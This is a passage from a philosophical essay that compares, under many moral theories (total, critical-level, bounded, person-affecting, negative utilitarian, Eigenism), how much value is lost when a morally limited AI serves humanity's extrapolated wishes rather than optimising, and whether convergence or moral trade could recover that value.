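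The two arguments for a large loss are also in tension. On a linear view, the best future may consist of one ideal arrangement copied across billions of galaxies, which looks like the repetitive world in *Value is Fragile*. The conflict is mild if the ideal arrangement is a whole planet with a rich history. But if it is a moment of bliss in something the size of a sugar cube, Yudkowsky would regard the linear view's best future as a disaster, and a linear hedonist would think the same of his. So the two arguments can't be added together as if both were about the same missing value.

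### How sturdy is the model?

The figure of 0.125 depends on several assumptions and can change a lot if they change. The table keeps five factors and measures the loss against a future that scores 1 on all of them.

| Assumption | Average value | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| All five factors random and independent | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Two secured at 1, three random and independent | 0.125 | 0.875 |
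| All five random, but always equal to one another | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Two secured at 1, three random but always equal | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All five independent, but never below 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

In *How to make the future better* (2025), MacAskill notes that correlation between factors can by itself raise the expected value. When the factors tend to go well together, excellent scores coincide more often, even though no single factor improves on average. He concludes that one decision-maker may do better in expectation than many, even if the one handles each issue slightly worse. With perfectly correlated factors, the average score could fall from 0.5 to 0.36 before the expected value dropped to that of five independent factors. MacAskill nonetheless warns against people who try to concentrate power in their own hands.

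The three shortfalls might well be correlated. People who care about beings they will never meet would probably care about how many there are, how well they live and how long their resources last, while people who don't care would neglect all three. The shortfalls may therefore act more like a single factor, which would make the human-serving AI's result better on average, but also riskier, than if the shortfalls were independent.

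The last row of the table represents Grace's objection to fragility. If human wishes come close to what matters on every factor, the scores still multiply to more than half the value of the best future. Forethought's evidence doesn't show that scores should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model shows how large the loss would be if they were.

The size of the loss also depends on how many factors determine value. In a comment on the essay's summary, Carl Shulman argued that if there are a great many, any improvement will still leave many of them wrong, and the result will still be an extreme failure. Going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum is a tenfold gain but almost nothing compared with success. He concluded that worlds where things tend to go right matter far more. MacAskill agreed if there are a hundred factors, but not necessarily if there are five.

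The scale also becomes less useful with a hundred factors. Another commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether much of the value might lie in the best 0.01 percent of futures, above the point the scale labels 1. Those futures supply only about 0.2 percent of the expected value in the five-factor model, but more than 99 percent with a hundred factors. The best feasible future is then worth only about 10⁻²⁹ of a perfect one, so the model is of little use for comparing an actual future with the best.

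Scores in the model never fall below 0, so no future is worse than extinction. This overrates futures in which people might spread suffering across the galaxies. If one of the five factors were equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, the expected value would be 0. If several factors could be negative, the model would give absurd results, because two terrible scores would multiply to a good one.

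The omission is less serious for the human-serving AI. The clearest ways for a future to be worse than extinction involve mass torture or the deliberate creation of wretched lives, and the AI's moral limits forbid it to cause either. A few possibilities remain, such as trillions of happy but very short lives, which on a critical-level view could make the world worse even if creating them wronged no one.

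Forethought also assumes that nobody tries harder to bring about the best outcome than people do today. Deliberate effort could push several factors towards 1 at once, and a human-serving AI would make that effort if humanity wanted it to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, reports that after considering such efforts and the scope for compromise, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. He had previously put it below 1 percent. His estimate covers human futures in general, including those without an AI that refuses to do wrong.

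People can live well in a future that has a low value on this scale. Those in the common-sense utopia would be just as happy if the rest of the universe didn't exist. A human-use future worth 0.001 would contain as much value as 20 million galaxies put to their best possible use, and the shared future would contain about a thousand times more.

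## How the answer depends on the true moral theory

The values given so far for the human-use and shared futures mostly assume a linear view. Other moral theories imply that the same futures lose nearly all value, lose none, or are worse than extinction. To compare the theories, this section applies the same made-up numbers to each. Resources that support a life with a well-being of 10 in human hands would support a life with a well-being of 100 if put to their best use. One part in a billion of the resources people use goes to something bad, and galaxies put to the best use contain nothing bad. The morally best use of the distant galaxies in the shared future, however, depends on the theory.

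### Totals, thresholds and averages

On the total view, the shared future is worth almost 1 and the human-use future is worth 0.1. The idle future is worth five trillionths, because people use one galaxy in 20 billion and get a tenth of the value it could produce.

Prioritarians think a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines prioritarian views as those that adjust each person's well-being using a curve that rises but never gets steeper, and then add up the results. If the curve is the square root, a life at 10 counts for 3.2 and a life at 100 counts for 10, so the value of the human-use future rises to 0.32. The idle future is still nearly worthless because the number of lives counts in full.

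Both views lead to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. However wonderful the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Critical-level views can avoid this. With a threshold of *c*, the human-use future is worth

(10 − *c*) / (100 − *c*),

which is 0.05 if *c* is 5 and −0.125 if *c* is 20. In the second case extinction would be better, even though almost everyone in the human-use future is glad to be alive. Tarsney and Thomas note that a positive threshold has drawbacks that are arguably worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, creating a few tormented people can be better than creating a great many mildly happy ones.

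On the average view, a world is as good as the average well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. If past lives averaged about zero, the idle and human-use futures would both be worth 0.1, because their people are equally well off and the number of people doesn't matter. The shared future might lose almost all its potential value. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is a single giant mind with enormous well-being, and five billion people live around each of the Milky Way's 200 billion stars. The 20 billion giant minds in the other galaxies would make up only one in 50 billion of the population. By keeping their galaxy, humans would cut the average to about one 50-billionth of what it could have been.

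This calculation leaves out everyone whom humanity cannot affect, such as past people and animals and distant aliens. Suppose there are *n* such lives with an average well-being of *a*. Adding *m* lives with an average of *w* raises the overall average by

*m*(*w* − *a*) / (*n* + *m*).

If *n* is far larger than *m*, the denominator hardly changes, and the gain is almost proportional to *m*(*w* − *a*), as in a critical-level view with *a* as the threshold. Tarsney and Thomas prove this and similar results, such as that several egalitarian views converge with prioritarian ones.

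They give the example of ten billion people with a well-being of 1. On the average view, if no one else exists, raising them all to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5. But if there are also 10¹⁵ background lives that average 1, creating a trillion new people at 1.5 is about 50 times as good as raising the ten billion to 2.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly larger than the number who could ever live in the region humanity can affect. If so, the average view also makes the idle future a near-total loss. If most background lives are animal lives with welfare close to zero, the average view gives about the same results as the total view. The same applies to variable-value views, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average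 view for large ones. For that reason, Tarsney groups them with the average view in a talk about these results, *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Forethought points out that, on a linear view, a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. Many people find that ranking absurd, even if nobody has to take the gamble, and this is one reason to adopt a bounded view.

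The most natural bounded view puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. Let *U* be the value that exists whatever humanity does, and *x* the value that humanity adds. One curve with a ceiling of 1 is

(*U* + *x*) / (*U* + *x* + *K*),

where *K* sets how quickly value approaches the ceiling. If the best feasible future would add a millionth of *U*, then half of that contribution is worth at most 0.50000025 of the whole. Over so short a stretch the curve is practically a straight line, so the three futures get the same values as on the total view.

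This argument works only if the universe already contains a great deal of value. Forethought thinks it does, because leading cosmological theories imply that the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole universe, and there are probably vast numbers of alien civilisations beyond it. If there were nothing of value elsewhere, *U* would be zero, and half of humanity's best contribution could be worth 99.9 percent as much as all of it for a small enough *K*. But if there are infinitely many good lives elsewhere, the universe may already have the maximum possible value. No human future would then be better than extinction, and the scale from 0 to 1 would be meaningless.

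Even someone with a linear view might find that extra galaxies soon add little. Forethought suggests that a classical utilitarian might use them to seek a small chance of producing infinite value, or to bargain with civilisations beyond physical reach by predicting what those civilisations would do in return. The utilitarian would try the most promising methods first, so later resources would add less. The Milky Way alone might then be enough for much of the possible value, but only if its inhabitants devoted it to these unusual projects.

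### Counting only the difference humanity makes

For a ceiling to reduce the importance of distant galaxies, it has to apply to humanity's own contribution, and it has to be low. Let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia around a single star, let one unit of bad be its equal and opposite, and let

*B*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1).

The utopia alone is then worth 0.5. There are two ways to count *g* units of good and *b* units of bad:

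- separately, as *B*(*g*) − *B*(*b*)
- jointly, as *B*(*g* − *b*).

Five goods and no bads come to 0.83 whether goods and bads are counted separately or jointly. Adding five more goods and one bad lowers the total to 0.41 if they are counted separately, but raises it to 0.90 if they are counted jointly.

Forethought thinks counting goods and bads separately is more natural, but shows that it makes very good futures extremely hard to reach. If a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and uses just one for something bad, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so about half the value is lost. The same fraction of global wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

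In the test futures, one part in a billion of the Milky Way amounts to 200 stars' worth of bads. This reduces the value of both the idle and the shared future to 0.005, and the 20 billion well-used galaxies make no difference because the value of the goods is already near its ceiling. The human-use future contains ten trillion stars' worth of bads and is worth 10⁻¹³. On this theory, keeping a single galaxy for humanity can eliminate almost all of the future's value.

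The result depends on what counts as a bad. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, OscarD finds separate counting implausible, partly because it is hard to say whether the units are moments, whole lives or galaxies. A careful AI might keep the total below one star's worth if the units are whole lives, because the griefs within a happy life wouldn't count as bads. If the units are moments, every toothache counts, and a galaxy of ordinary humans would almost certainly contain more than one star's worth.

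There may also be no limit to how much bad things can lower a future's value. In that case, the idle future is worth −199 and the human-use future about −10¹³. Forethought considers any meaningful limit implausible, because such a limit would imply that, in a world already near it, adding an enormous amount of suffering is acceptable if it brings a few extra goods.

Joint counting gives the opposite answer. The idle future falls short of the ceiling by five parts in a trillion, and the human-use future by even less. Even if 40 percent of what people made were bad, the surplus of good over bad would bring the human-use future almost to 1. If joint counting is correct, then people who think a galaxy of flourishing humans is about as good as things can get are right.

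One of Forethought's several objections is that a small change can make a large difference to the total value. If a million galaxies of goods exactly cancel out a million galaxies of bads, adding one utopia around one star raises the total from 0, the value of extinction, to 0.5, which is enough for a mostly-great future.

Forethought also objects that bounding only humanity's difference violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Under one plan, humanity adds 10 units in either case, and under a second, it adds 21 if the aliens produced nothing and 1 if they produced 10. The universe ends up with 10 or 20 units under the first plan and 11 or 21 under the second,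 again with equal probability, so the second is better for the universe. But on the curve above, humanity's contribution has a higher expected value under the first plan (0.91) than under the second (0.73).

OscarD proposes avoiding the tipping problem by multiplying average well-being by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star among two million galaxies barely changes the average, so the total no longer jumps. MacAskill agrees that this avoids the problem and credits the basic idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. But he says the view must still apply only to the difference humanity makes, since otherwise it is linear in practice. The dominance objection therefore remains. He also thinks that near-term extinction would probably have a very positive expected value on this view. OscarD accepts both criticisms as important.

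The proposal also loses much of what made joint counting attractive. With a ceiling on the number of beings but not on their average well-being, the idle and human-use futures are both worth 0.1, because people live a tenth as well as the best-off beings could.

MacAskill's worry about extinction arises because there is no limit to how bad a future can be. If there is a 99 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 1 percent chance of one a thousand times as bad as the best is good, the expected value is about −9 times the value of the best future. Forethought adds that extinction might still be worse than survival if aliens would then settle the same region and were even more likely than humans to fill it with suffering.

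### People who already exist

On a strict person-affecting view, new happy lives add no value, so filling distant galaxies with super-beneficiaries would be no better than leaving them empty. The best use of those galaxies is to benefit the present population. The shared and human-use futures are both worth almost 1 if people know what is good for them. The idle future is also worth almost 1 if satisfaction follows the saturating curve, but only 0.71 if it follows the logarithmic one.

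The loss could be larger if people can change the kind of minds they have. Shulman and Bostrom note that faster thinking can benefit individuals who already exist, so it matters especially on person-affecting views. Someone who became a digital mind could buy more subjective years per calendar year, at first almost in proportion to the money spent, but additional years would become more expensive as speeds approached the limits of technology. If other ways of extending or enriching a life had no such limits, present people could benefit from whole galaxies, and leaving those galaxies unused would again lose most of the value.

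A weaker version, which only gives existing people extra weight, makes little difference at cosmic scale. If each of the eight billion people alive today counted as much as a million new people, together they would count as much as 8 × 10¹⁵ new people, far fewer than the 10⁴⁷ simulated lives that the reachable universe could support each century. The view protects present people only if it gives them astronomically large extra weight or a claim to a fixed share of resources.

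### When suffering counts for more

Giving suffering mild extra weight barely changes the results either. If bads count a thousand times as much as equal goods, the human-use future loses only a millionth of its value, because so little in it is bad. But if 1 percent of what people made were bad, a weight of about 100 would make that future's total value negative.

Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so for them the best possible future contains none. A universe without minds would meet that standard, but human extinction would not leave such a universe, because wild animals would outlive humanity and many of them suffer. The best feasible future would end their suffering without creating any more. It would therefore be better than extinction, and we can assign it the value 1. If extinction did leave a universe without minds, the best feasible future would be no better than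 extinction and the scale would not work.

Suppose Earth is the only place within reach where animals suffer, and the AI ends all of that suffering. On any reasonable estimate, this prevents less than one star's worth of bads. People in the Milky Way create 200 stars' worth, so the idle future is worth −199 or less. The shared future is also worth −199 or less, since the best use of the other galaxies is to keep them free of suffering. The human-use future is about 50 billion times worse, because people create bads at the same rate at every star.

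The AI's moral limits matter far more on this theory than on the linear one. If creating wretched lives is always wrong, and a human-serving AI prevents them all, most of the loss may disappear. Strict negative utilitarians would still count the ordinary pain that remains.

### What makes a life or a civilisation good

The well-being scores of 10 and 100 fit hedonist, preference and objective-list theories. The choice among these theories affects the gap between the scores, but not how well-being adds up across lives.

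Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds would still have a large advantage under objective-list theories. A digital mind could start life with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong, whereas every human adult has done some wrong. It might have more and deeper friendships and sustain them for far longer. If the best achievements come from pursuing difficult goals through plans within plans, a mind that never tired or lost interest could achieve more than any person. The human-use future might then be worth less than 0.1, even though it is full of friendship and learning.

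Serving humanity within moral limits seems to lose less value on an Aristotelian view, on which a being flourishes by realising its own nature. A person can do this about as fully as a digital mind can, and Shulman and Bostrom find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would mean. The loss then comes mostly from people needing more energy. If a digital mind needs only 1/120 as much energy as a person, a galaxy of biological humans would do 1/120 as much good as a galaxy of digital minds that flourish equally well. People could avoid most of that loss by becoming digital themselves.

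Preference theories widen the gap again if machines' preferences are easy to satisfy. Some philosophers count only preferences that are reasonable or that the individual endorses, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could meet such conditions. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed his arguments that AIs could deserve moral consideration without having any experiences. If he is right, the best use of a galaxy might be to fill it with minds whose preferences are satisfied but who feel nothing, which a hedonist would consider worthless.

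Perfectionists may care more about a civilisation's greatest achievements than about the number of people who live well. A theorem only needs to be proved once, so a second galaxy of mathematicians is useful only for theorems the first one missed. Suppose 10²⁵ people live in the Milky Way over its whole history and their achievements follow a bell curve. Their greatest achievement would be about 84 percent as far above average as the greatest achievement of 20 billion times as many people. The idle future would then lose little compared with the human-use future. But if the distribution of achievement has a fat enough tail, the greatest achievement grows almost in proportion to the number of people, and leaving the other galaxies empty again loses nearly everything.

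### Giving humans special weight

A simple form of partiality multiplies the value of human well-being by a constant. If humans count five times as much as other beings, the value of the human-use future rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If they count ten times as much, human lives are the best use of resources, and that future is worth almost 1. The idle future is still nearly worthless, because this kind of partiality is also a reason to want more humans.

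Shulman and Bostrom observe that partiality towards members of our own community would not exclude all digital minds. People may have closer ties to an AI that has been their adviser or assistant than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, builds a whole theory around such ties. An agent should maximise

*S* = Σ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is a being's well-being and *c*ᵢ is its connectedness to the agent. In one version, an identity is a collection of tiles, such as memories, values and shared projects. Tiles that contain more information count for more, and everyone who carries a tile splits the credit for it equally. The weights then add up to 1 however many beings exist, so at any moment *S* is a weighted average of well-being, and filling more galaxies with equally happy people leaves it unchanged.

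Hendrycks applies the formula to communities as well as individuals. He imagines a mayor of Chicago who sells the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human joy. He thinks the mayor would betray the community whose history and institutions a mayor is supposed to protect, though a utilitarian might approve. Similarly, he rejects replacing a billion joyful humans with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living.

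AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) recommends Eigenism over utilitarianism and attacks the proposal to give humans 0.01 percent of all resources, under which "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium." The essay argues that utilitarians who couldn't secure both the AIs' share and the humans' share would almost certainly choose the AIs' share. This is a reason to worry about who controls the decision, but it doesn't show that the proposal would be bad for humans if carried out in full.

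Eigenism also doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose distant super-beneficiaries carry 1 percent of humanity's pattern, such as basic reasoning. Because they vastly outnumber humans, they take almost all the credit for that 1 percent. The shared future scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9, while the idle and human-use futures each score 10 and so are worth 0.92. If the super-beneficiaries had a well-being of 10,000 instead of 100, those two futures would each be worth only 0.09. Hendrycks expects stable value systems to filter out such generic overlap, which would bring all three futures close to 1.

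The formula protects humans even less against replacement by blissful minds that carry human history. If a million digital minds held a copy of every human memory, the formula would give them nearly all the credit for the human pattern. Replacing humans with them would raise the score from 10 to 100. Hendrycks's argument against replacement therefore works only when the new minds don't carry human history.

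In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that, under the theory's rule for copies, if Bob is being tortured, creating a million copies of him who are also being tortured would add nothing bad, because the copies would just share Bob's weight. The formula does imply this, which is a serious defect in a theory meant for minds that are easy to copy.

Without the rule, scale would matter again. The same post reports rough estimates from Hendrycks's appendix, on which a person counts about 360 billion times as much to themselves as a foreign stranger does. At that weight, 10⁴⁷ strangers would still count as much as 3 × 10³⁵ copies of oneself. If each stranger has a fixed weight, however small, enough strangers will dominate the total.

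### When futures cannot be compared

All these values require any two futures to be comparable, which Forethought calls "a very substantive assumption". The philosopher John Broome has raised a problem for the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a world without Ada is exactly as good as one where she has a well-being of 50, and also exactly as good as one where she has 90. Then the two worlds with Ada would be equally good, even though the one where she has 90 is better for her and worse for nobody. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that the world without Ada isn't comparable with at least one of the others.

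Tarsney and Thomas point out that a set of value functions can often represent a theory with such gaps. One future is better than another only if it scores higher on every function. Suppose the set contains the total view, the prioritarian view with square roots, and the critical-level view with a threshold of 5. The human-use future scores 0.1, 0.32 and 0.05 on these functions, respectively, so the value forgone ranges from 0.68 to 0.95. A gamble with more than a 32 percent chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is better than the human-use future. A gamble with less than a 5 percent chance is worse. Between those limits, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good.

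On a theory where futures with different populations are never comparable, there is no range to calculate, so the question of how much value is lost has no answer. The two AIs might then behave alike. An optimising AI would often find many futures that are not worse than any other, and it could choose among them according to what humans want. If the human-serving AI chose one of the same futures, it would not be giving up a better one.

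Both AIs would still have to keep track of earlier choices. Suppose one of them gives up a plan for a billion flourishing galaxies in favour of an incomparable plan with fewer but better lives, and later exchanges that plan for 900 million galaxies of the original kind. Neither step makes things worse, but the result is clearly worse than the first plan.

### Where the loss comes from

The table uses the same facts throughout. "Almost 1" means that the loss is negligible.

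| Theory | Shared future | Idle future | Human-use future | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | Every galaxy counts separately |
| Prioritarian, square root | Almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.32 | Gains to the well-off count for less |
| Critical level of 5 | Almost 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.05 | Each life must clear a threshold |
| Critical level of 20 | Almost 1 | −6 × 10⁻¹² | −0.125 | Human lives fall below the threshold |
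| Average or variable-value, large background | As critical-level | As critical-level | As critical-level | The background average is the threshold |
| Ceiling on the whole universe | Almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | Humanity's part is too small for the curve to bend |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, separate | 0.005 | 0.005 | 10⁻¹³ | A few bads outweigh any number of goods |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, joint | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | One good galaxy nearly reaches the ceiling |
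| OscarD's variable-value view | Almost 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Numbers level off but quality does not |
| Strict person-affecting | Almost 1 | 0.71 to almost 1 | Almost 1 | Only present people count |
| Strict negative utilitarian | −199 or less | −199 or less | About −10¹³ or less | Only suffering counts |
| Objective-list | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Depends on the goods | Lives add up, but the best life differs |
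| Perfectionist, bell curve | Almost 1 | About 0.84 of the human-use future | Depends on human peaks | More people raise the record slowly |
| Human well-being counts tenfold | Almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Almost 1 | Human lives are the best use |
| Eigenism, 1 percent overlap | Almost 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Only connected well-being counts |

Most of the differences in the idle column come from how each theory values the number of good lives. The idle future is nearly worthless if good lives keep adding value in proportion to their number. It can do well only if the value of additional lives levels off or new lives don't count. Forethought argues that few plausible theories cap total value at a level low enough for the idle future to do well. The strict person-affecting view avoids the need for a cap because it doesn't count new lives, but it faces the problem raised by the world without Ada.

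The human-use future is already large in scale, so its value depends mainly on quality. That value ranges from −0.125 to almost 1 among theories that agree on the value of filling the galaxies and disagree only about how good human lives are compared with the alternatives. Learning that value is linear would settle how good the idle future is, but it would barely narrow this range.

In the table, the weight a theory gives to bads is the only feature that ruins the shared future. If a single star's worth of misery can cancel half the value of everything else, a one-galaxy reserve can't be defended on the usual ground that it uses a tiny fraction of all resources. A designer who takes such theories seriously should worry more about what happens inside the reserve than about its size.

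Partiality can reduce the loss by making human lives a better use of resources or by making distant lives matter less. Favouring humans as a species has the first effect, so it reduces the loss if humans use the resources but barely reduces it if the resources sit idle. Favouring particular people or communities can reduce the loss in both cases, but only if there is a limit on how much all strangers matter together, as well as on how much each one matters.

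## Whether humanity's own wishes would supply the missing value

The values given so far for the human-use future hold people's wishes fixed, but the human-serving AI follows their extrapolated wishes, meaning what they would want on reflection. If they would want the distant galaxies put to their best use, serving them loses almost no value under any moral theory.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers two ways humanity's own wishes could supply the missing value. Most people might come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, or a minority might hold it and trade with everyone else for the galaxies. The essay is pessimistic about general agreement and more hopeful about trade. However, it is about human society after advanced AI arrives, and several of its arguments have different implications for an AI that acts on extrapolated wishes.

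### Would most people come to agree?

General agreement would help only if people agreed on the right view and cared enough to act on it. They would also need to want whatever is best, even if it differs from what they now believe is best. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she wants the good *de dicto*, she would switch to something else on learning that it was better. If only a small share of possible futures are very good, people who care only about particular good things will reach one only by luck.

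People already agree a lot about what is good. Those with very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence about people's ultimate aims. Those aims could diverge once people can design minds.

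Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Forethought models this as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting a million times as long would leave them a thousand times as far apart. This model assumes that nothing draws people towards the truth. If better arguments pull them towards it even weakly, the distance eventually stops growing, at a level that depends on the strength of the pull relative to the randomness.

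The history of moral progress might be evidence of such a pull. Over the past few centuries, attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved in much of the world. Forethought replies that people today learned their standards from that same history, so they would naturally think it led in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case the trend could end when human labour loses its economic value. Progress also looks less steady by some standards. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, which a total utilitarian might consider much better.

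A more serious problem is that much past progress happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who never come into existence or digital minds designed to be content. Likewise, nobody in the human-use future would have a grievance about most of the value it lacks, so nobody would protest to get it.

OscarD, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggests another source of progress. A few people actively look for moral truth, and over generations they might change everyone else's views. Moorhouse replies that this works only if true views are also persuasive, and false ones may spread better. OscarD thinks a small push toward the truth would be enough unless true views tend to be less persuasive than false ones. The risk that false views win out is smaller for the human-serving AI, because the views that matter are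 those that would persuade people who know more and think better.

### What people would want and what they would choose

Advanced AI could give each person billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, but Forethought doubts that people would act on the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might likewise choose AI advisers that never question their religion or politics. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger after endless reflection, but they would probably buy the present anyway. Even people willing to listen might not follow the argument, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to understand why online privacy matters.

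All these obstacles can keep people from acting on the conclusions they would reach on reflection. The human-serving AI avoids them by definition, because it acts on those conclusions whether or not anyone actually reaches them. This may be its greatest advantage over a society in which people do as they choose.

Extrapolation has limits, though, because under Yudkowsky's definition people also become more like the people they wish they were. A man who wishes always to put his wife first doesn't wish to become impartial, and a believer may wish never to lose her faith. If the AI respects such wishes, many attachments that compete with impartial morality will survive. Overriding them may produce a result so alien to living people that it is hard to call it humanity's will.

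Ordinary attachments, such as love for one's wife, would hardly affect how distant galaxies are used, because they take few resources to satisfy. Insatiable wants, such as a wish for ever more copies of oneself, are the real threat. Reflection could remove such a want if it depended on a mistake, for example about personal identity, but a person who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly could still have it.

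*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the EA Forum, questions whether reflection is the right way to find moral truth. If people perceive moral truth through something like a sense, more reasoning might not bring them closer to it, and an AI without that sense might mislead them. This is a good reason to doubt that extrapolated wishes would be morally accurate. But an AI that tries to do what is morally best also has to discover moral truth somehow, so the objection applies to it too.

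### An alien truth or no common truth

Forethought's main argument against expecting general agreement is a dilemma. Suppose moral realists are right that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Those truths may well strike most people as strange, and people may not want what morality recommends. If internalists about moral judgment are right that believing an act to be wrong always brings some motivation to avoid it, people might avoid learning truths that would make them give up things they want. If externalists are right that people can sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it, everyone might learn the truth and ignore it, as people do when they accept that they should give to charity but don't.

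Extrapolation weakens the internalist half of this argument. The AI acts on what people would want if they knew more, so they can't avoid a moral truth by refusing to consider it. On the internalist view, knowing that truth would give them all at least some desire for the best outcome. That might still not be enough, because a galaxy collector who cares 1 percent more about the collection than about the good would give nothing to the good. On the externalist view, extrapolated people could know exactly what is best and want something else entirely.

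For the case where moral realism is false, Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, the view that each person should aim at roughly the outcome they would prefer after ideal reflection. Morality then fits people's wishes much better, but each person has their own standard. Carlsmith noted that even two classical utilitarians might favour different kinds of hedonium. Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality. Forethought concludes that, without a shared fact to guide them, two people would be about as likely to settle on the same ideal experience as to pick the same needle from "an astronomical haystack".

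People also reflect in different ways. One person may give great weight to simple theories and another to strong intuitions, and they may differ in how far they let reflection move them from their original views.

Some early readers objected that, on reflection, they would want other people's wishes to be satisfied, so a future that pleased others would also be good by their own standard. Forethought answers that everyone's reflective self may be so different that this prediction is like a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. That should make the objectors less confident, but people can want strangers to be satisfied without resembling them.

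The antirealist half of the dilemma may not apply to the human-serving AI, because Bostrom's safety clause shuts the AI down if there are no objective moral truths. It is unclear whether subjectivism would trigger the clause, since philosophers often classify it as a weak form of realism. If the AI stayed on, the loss would have no single value, because the same human-use future might be worth 0.9 by one person's reflective standard and 0.001 by another's.

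Forethought thinks that, on reflection, either very broad agreement or almost none is more likely than the outcome many people expect, in which humans agree with one another but aliens and AIs do not agree with them. Shared human nature seems too vague to lead people to a narrow target, and anything precise enough to do so, such as the strength of the best arguments, should influence other minds too. If so, convergence would probably save either most of the value or hardly any of it.

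This conclusion depends on the target being narrow. If human wishes come fairly close to what matters on every point, as Grace suggested, rough agreement among humans would be enough. A commenter on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) similarly expects near-optimal flourishing if people solve AI alignment, because most humans would endorse flourishing given enough time to think about it. Another commenter replied that people's ideas of near-optimal flourishing probably differ widely. Nearly everyone could endorse flourishing and still disagree about which use of a galaxy is a thousand times better than the rest.

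People might also bring about what is morally best without trying to. If people can directly feel how good an experience is, even selfish people would recognise the best experiences and seek them out. But those experiences might require minds so unlike a human's that nobody could have them and remain the same person. Selfish people would also have no reason to create more beings to enjoy them.

### How a minority could acquire the galaxies

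In a moral trade, each side believes the exchange makes the world better. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

Forethought applies the idea to space. Most people might have a common-sense view on which a flourishing Milky Way achieves nearly all possible value, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as many galaxies as possible. Suppose one person in a thousand is a utilitarian and everyone starts with an equal claim to everything. Without trade, the utilitarians control 0.1 percent of the total, equivalent to 20 million galaxies, including about 200 million stars in the Milky Way. They offer the majority these nearby stars in exchange for the majority's share of all the other galaxies, which the majority has almost no use for. If the majority accepts, the result is the shared future, and the loss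 on a linear view falls to one part in 20 billion.

The majority doesn't have to care about the utilitarians' goals, but it must be nearly indifferent to distant space. If it valued the 200 million nearby stars only as much as a million distant galaxies, the utilitarians could trade the stars for just a million galaxies, which would raise their share from 0.1 percent to 0.105 percent. The majority must also accept what the utilitarians do with the galaxies. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who are content if their own region is how they want it and nothing elsewhere in the universe is morally repugnant. If they find hedonium repugnant, they will object to it however far away it is.

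People can also strike bargains when they differ in patience or attitude to risk. Some may want resources soon, while others are happy to wait. Some may accept a claim to a remote galaxy even though aliens might already have settled it. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts reliable and cheap, which would remove two common reasons such deals fail today.

Trade is far less useful between two linear views. Suppose half of humanity cares only about bliss and the other half only about wisdom, and each half owns ten billion galaxies. Each side achieves 0.5 by its own standards. Exchanging galaxies would gain them nothing, because each galaxy is worth as much to one side as to the other. Both can gain only by creating a "hybrid good", such as a society of beings who are very blissful and very wise. If that society is 90 percent as good as the ideal on each view, both sides move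 from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the ideal on each view is very specific, the best hybrid may be less than 50 percent as good, and each side will do better using its own galaxies for its own ideal.

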